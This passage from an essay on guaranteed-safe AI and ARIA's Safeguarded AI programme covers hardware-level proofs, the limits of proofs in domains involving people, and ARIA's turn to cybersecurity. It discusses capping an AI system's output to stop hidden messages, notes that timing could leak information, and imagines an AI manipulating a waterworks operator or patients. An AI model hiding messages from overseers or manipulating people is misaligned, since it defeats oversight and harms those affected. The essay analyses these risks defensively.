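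All of this assumes that the hardware works as specified. An attacker can defeat a bug-free program by using Rowhammer to flip bits in a memory chip. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend proofs down to the physical level, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, and prove from physics that each meets its specification and reveals any failure or tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Possible products include AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, chips that people can switch off remotely, and sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them.

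Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects. Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular device, but she agrees that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Omohundro adds that the proof must specify what an attacker can do. A proof about the software is enough if attackers can only send data, but engineers also need a physical model of the device if attackers can open the case.

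People can get around these proofs without touching the hardware. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. A fraudster could phone an employee, pretend to be from technical support, obtain a password and log in without violating the specification. The proof doesn't guarantee that only employees can log in, which is what the company wanted.

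### Limits that software can enforce on people

The premise that social systems have no stable laws or enforceable limits is also too strong. A bank can enforce an overdraft limit, and an auctioneer can enforce the rule that sets the price. Some averages are stable too. Ammann thinks the approach suits supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

She also proposes limiting how much an AI system can communicate. Suppose it has to produce a delivery schedule under requirements so strict that only one schedule meets them. If the verifier checks that the schedule is correct and that no other would be, the system can only deliver it or refuse. That choice conveys one bit of information, so the system cannot hide a message in the schedule.

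In the discussion of Ammann's reply, a critic asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Another commenter suggested extending the one-bit limit by assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, and restricting use of the system to stay below that number. Ten one-bit answers, for example, could form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different series. This approach limits the system's output instead of predicting how people will react to it. But the commenter conceded that nobody knows a safe number of bits, and that an AI system could also leak information through how long it takes to answer.

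Conversation needs far more than a few bits. A reply of 100 words, each chosen from 10,000, can carry up to about 1,300 bits. Ammann does not consider guaranteed-safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The restriction argument therefore remains strong for systems built to talk to people.

### The eight examples

Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight possible uses of guaranteed-safe AI. Sorting them by domain shows how far they depart from physics:

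| Use | What the world model covers | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | Program inputs and attackers' abilities | Software |
| Replacing old systems with bug-free ones | The old code's intended function | Software |
| Managing a data centre | Shared computers, separation of customers, secured hardware | Software and hardware |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate under different interventions | Physics and ecosystems |
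| Driving a car | The car, its surroundings, other road users, human preferences | Physics and people |
| Helping in the home | Layouts of homes, limits on the robot | Physics and people |
| Screening DNA orders | How molecular structure relates to disease | Biology |
| Diagnosing illness | The human body, environmental causes of disease | Biology and people |

None of the paper's eight examples involves running an economy or persuading anyone. But physics dominates few of them, so strictly restricting guaranteed-safe AI to physics-dominated domains would exclude most of them.

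Only the world model for the car explicitly includes people's behaviour, although several of the other specifications depend on it. The medical AI has to recommend effective treatment. If a drug cures 90% of the patients who take it, but only half of the patients advised to take it do so, the recommendation cures 45%, whereas a model of the body alone would predict 90%. The climate AI has to keep the climate stable, which may require governments to continue an intervention for decades, and a model of the atmosphere can't predict whether they will.

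Even replacing old software requires knowing what people intended it to do. If a payroll program rounds every payment down to the nearest euro, that may be a bug or a company policy. Someone has to say which, because the program's rules determine only what it does.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple's original plan listed possible early uses, including balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and directing signals in mobile networks. He intended to go beyond physics, and wanted experts in different fields to be able to connect their models, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. For the applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams and planned a second phase of £8.4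 million.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why it had stopped a competition to develop specialised machine learning, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million. Leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities he needed would soon arrive without it. ARIA would instead expand its modelling and proof tools to cover software, hardware and other areas. As a first demonstration, he favoured a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He said the focus had changed because developers get feedback faster in information technology and because people need better tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks.

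In 2026 ARIA moved its applications work to cybersecurity and dropped the planned second phase for physical systems. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA wrote that rapid progress had proved this false. Existing projects were to continue as planned. One team, SAILS, has interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

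Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new programme in May 2026. She said the change was made partly because countries had become less likely to agree in time that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper. The programme therefore concentrates on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and formal methods are unusually promising. Later uses could include energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices. By November 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team would try to break.

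None of these documents says that ARIA changed course because models of people or institutions had failed. ARIA's stated reasons would have applied even if such models had been succeeding, so the change is not evidence for the restriction argument.

Ammann's plan aims to make some scientific models, including macroeconomic ones, easier to audit and more useful for decisions, rather than to certify an AI system that acts on its own. She suggests this may mean shifting the target of verification "from correctness to consistency". For example, one part of an economic model might assume that builders will finish 200,000 homes next year, while another assumes only enough workers to build 120,000. A consistency check would find the contradiction, but it could not show which number was right.

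The same group includes climate and weather models, which rest on conservation laws. Supply chains, which depend on what people order, are among the fields where Ammann still hopes for checkable guarantees. Her division therefore does not separate physical systems from social ones. It is closer to the one she drew in 2025, when she wrote that guaranteed-safe AI suits well-understood fields that chaotic behaviour does not dominate.

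### What a restriction would leave out

Guaranteed-safe AI would affect people even if developers used it only for physical systems. Suppose a verified grid controller has to keep the frequency within safe limits. During a 200-megawatt shortage, it can do so by disconnecting either of two districts that each use 200 megawatts. Either choice meets the specification, even if the controller picks the same district every time. Designers could add a rule that the districts take turns, and a verifier could prove that the controller follows it. But residents who expect to lose power may buy generators or move away, and the proof would not cover that. This is why Worden wants world models to include people's reactions.

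If a verified DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list, researchers may have to wait for permission to make a new vaccine. Some may keep using older machines that have no such check, and an attacker needs only one of those. A proof about each new machine therefore removes one way of making a dangerous virus, but doesn't prove that nobody can make one.

Some of the threats that motivate AI safety, including fraud, manipulation and misinformation, lie mostly outside the restricted domains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of current and near-future AI to show that guarantees are important. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. He also doubts that developers would accept the restriction, because conventional software cannot match machine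 learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Building AI systems that only answer questions would not be enough either, because a user could ask such a system for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat.

Ammann argues that many narrow applications of the approach could together protect much of society, because secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. She does not claim that the approach covers every threat.

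That protection can work even against persuasion, if the harm is physical. Suppose an AI system convinces a waterworks operator to order ten times the normal dose of chlorine. A verified controller that never exceeds the safe dose will not deliver that much, no matter who orders it or why. But if the AI system convinces a thousand patients to stop taking their medicine, there is no controller to prevent the harm.
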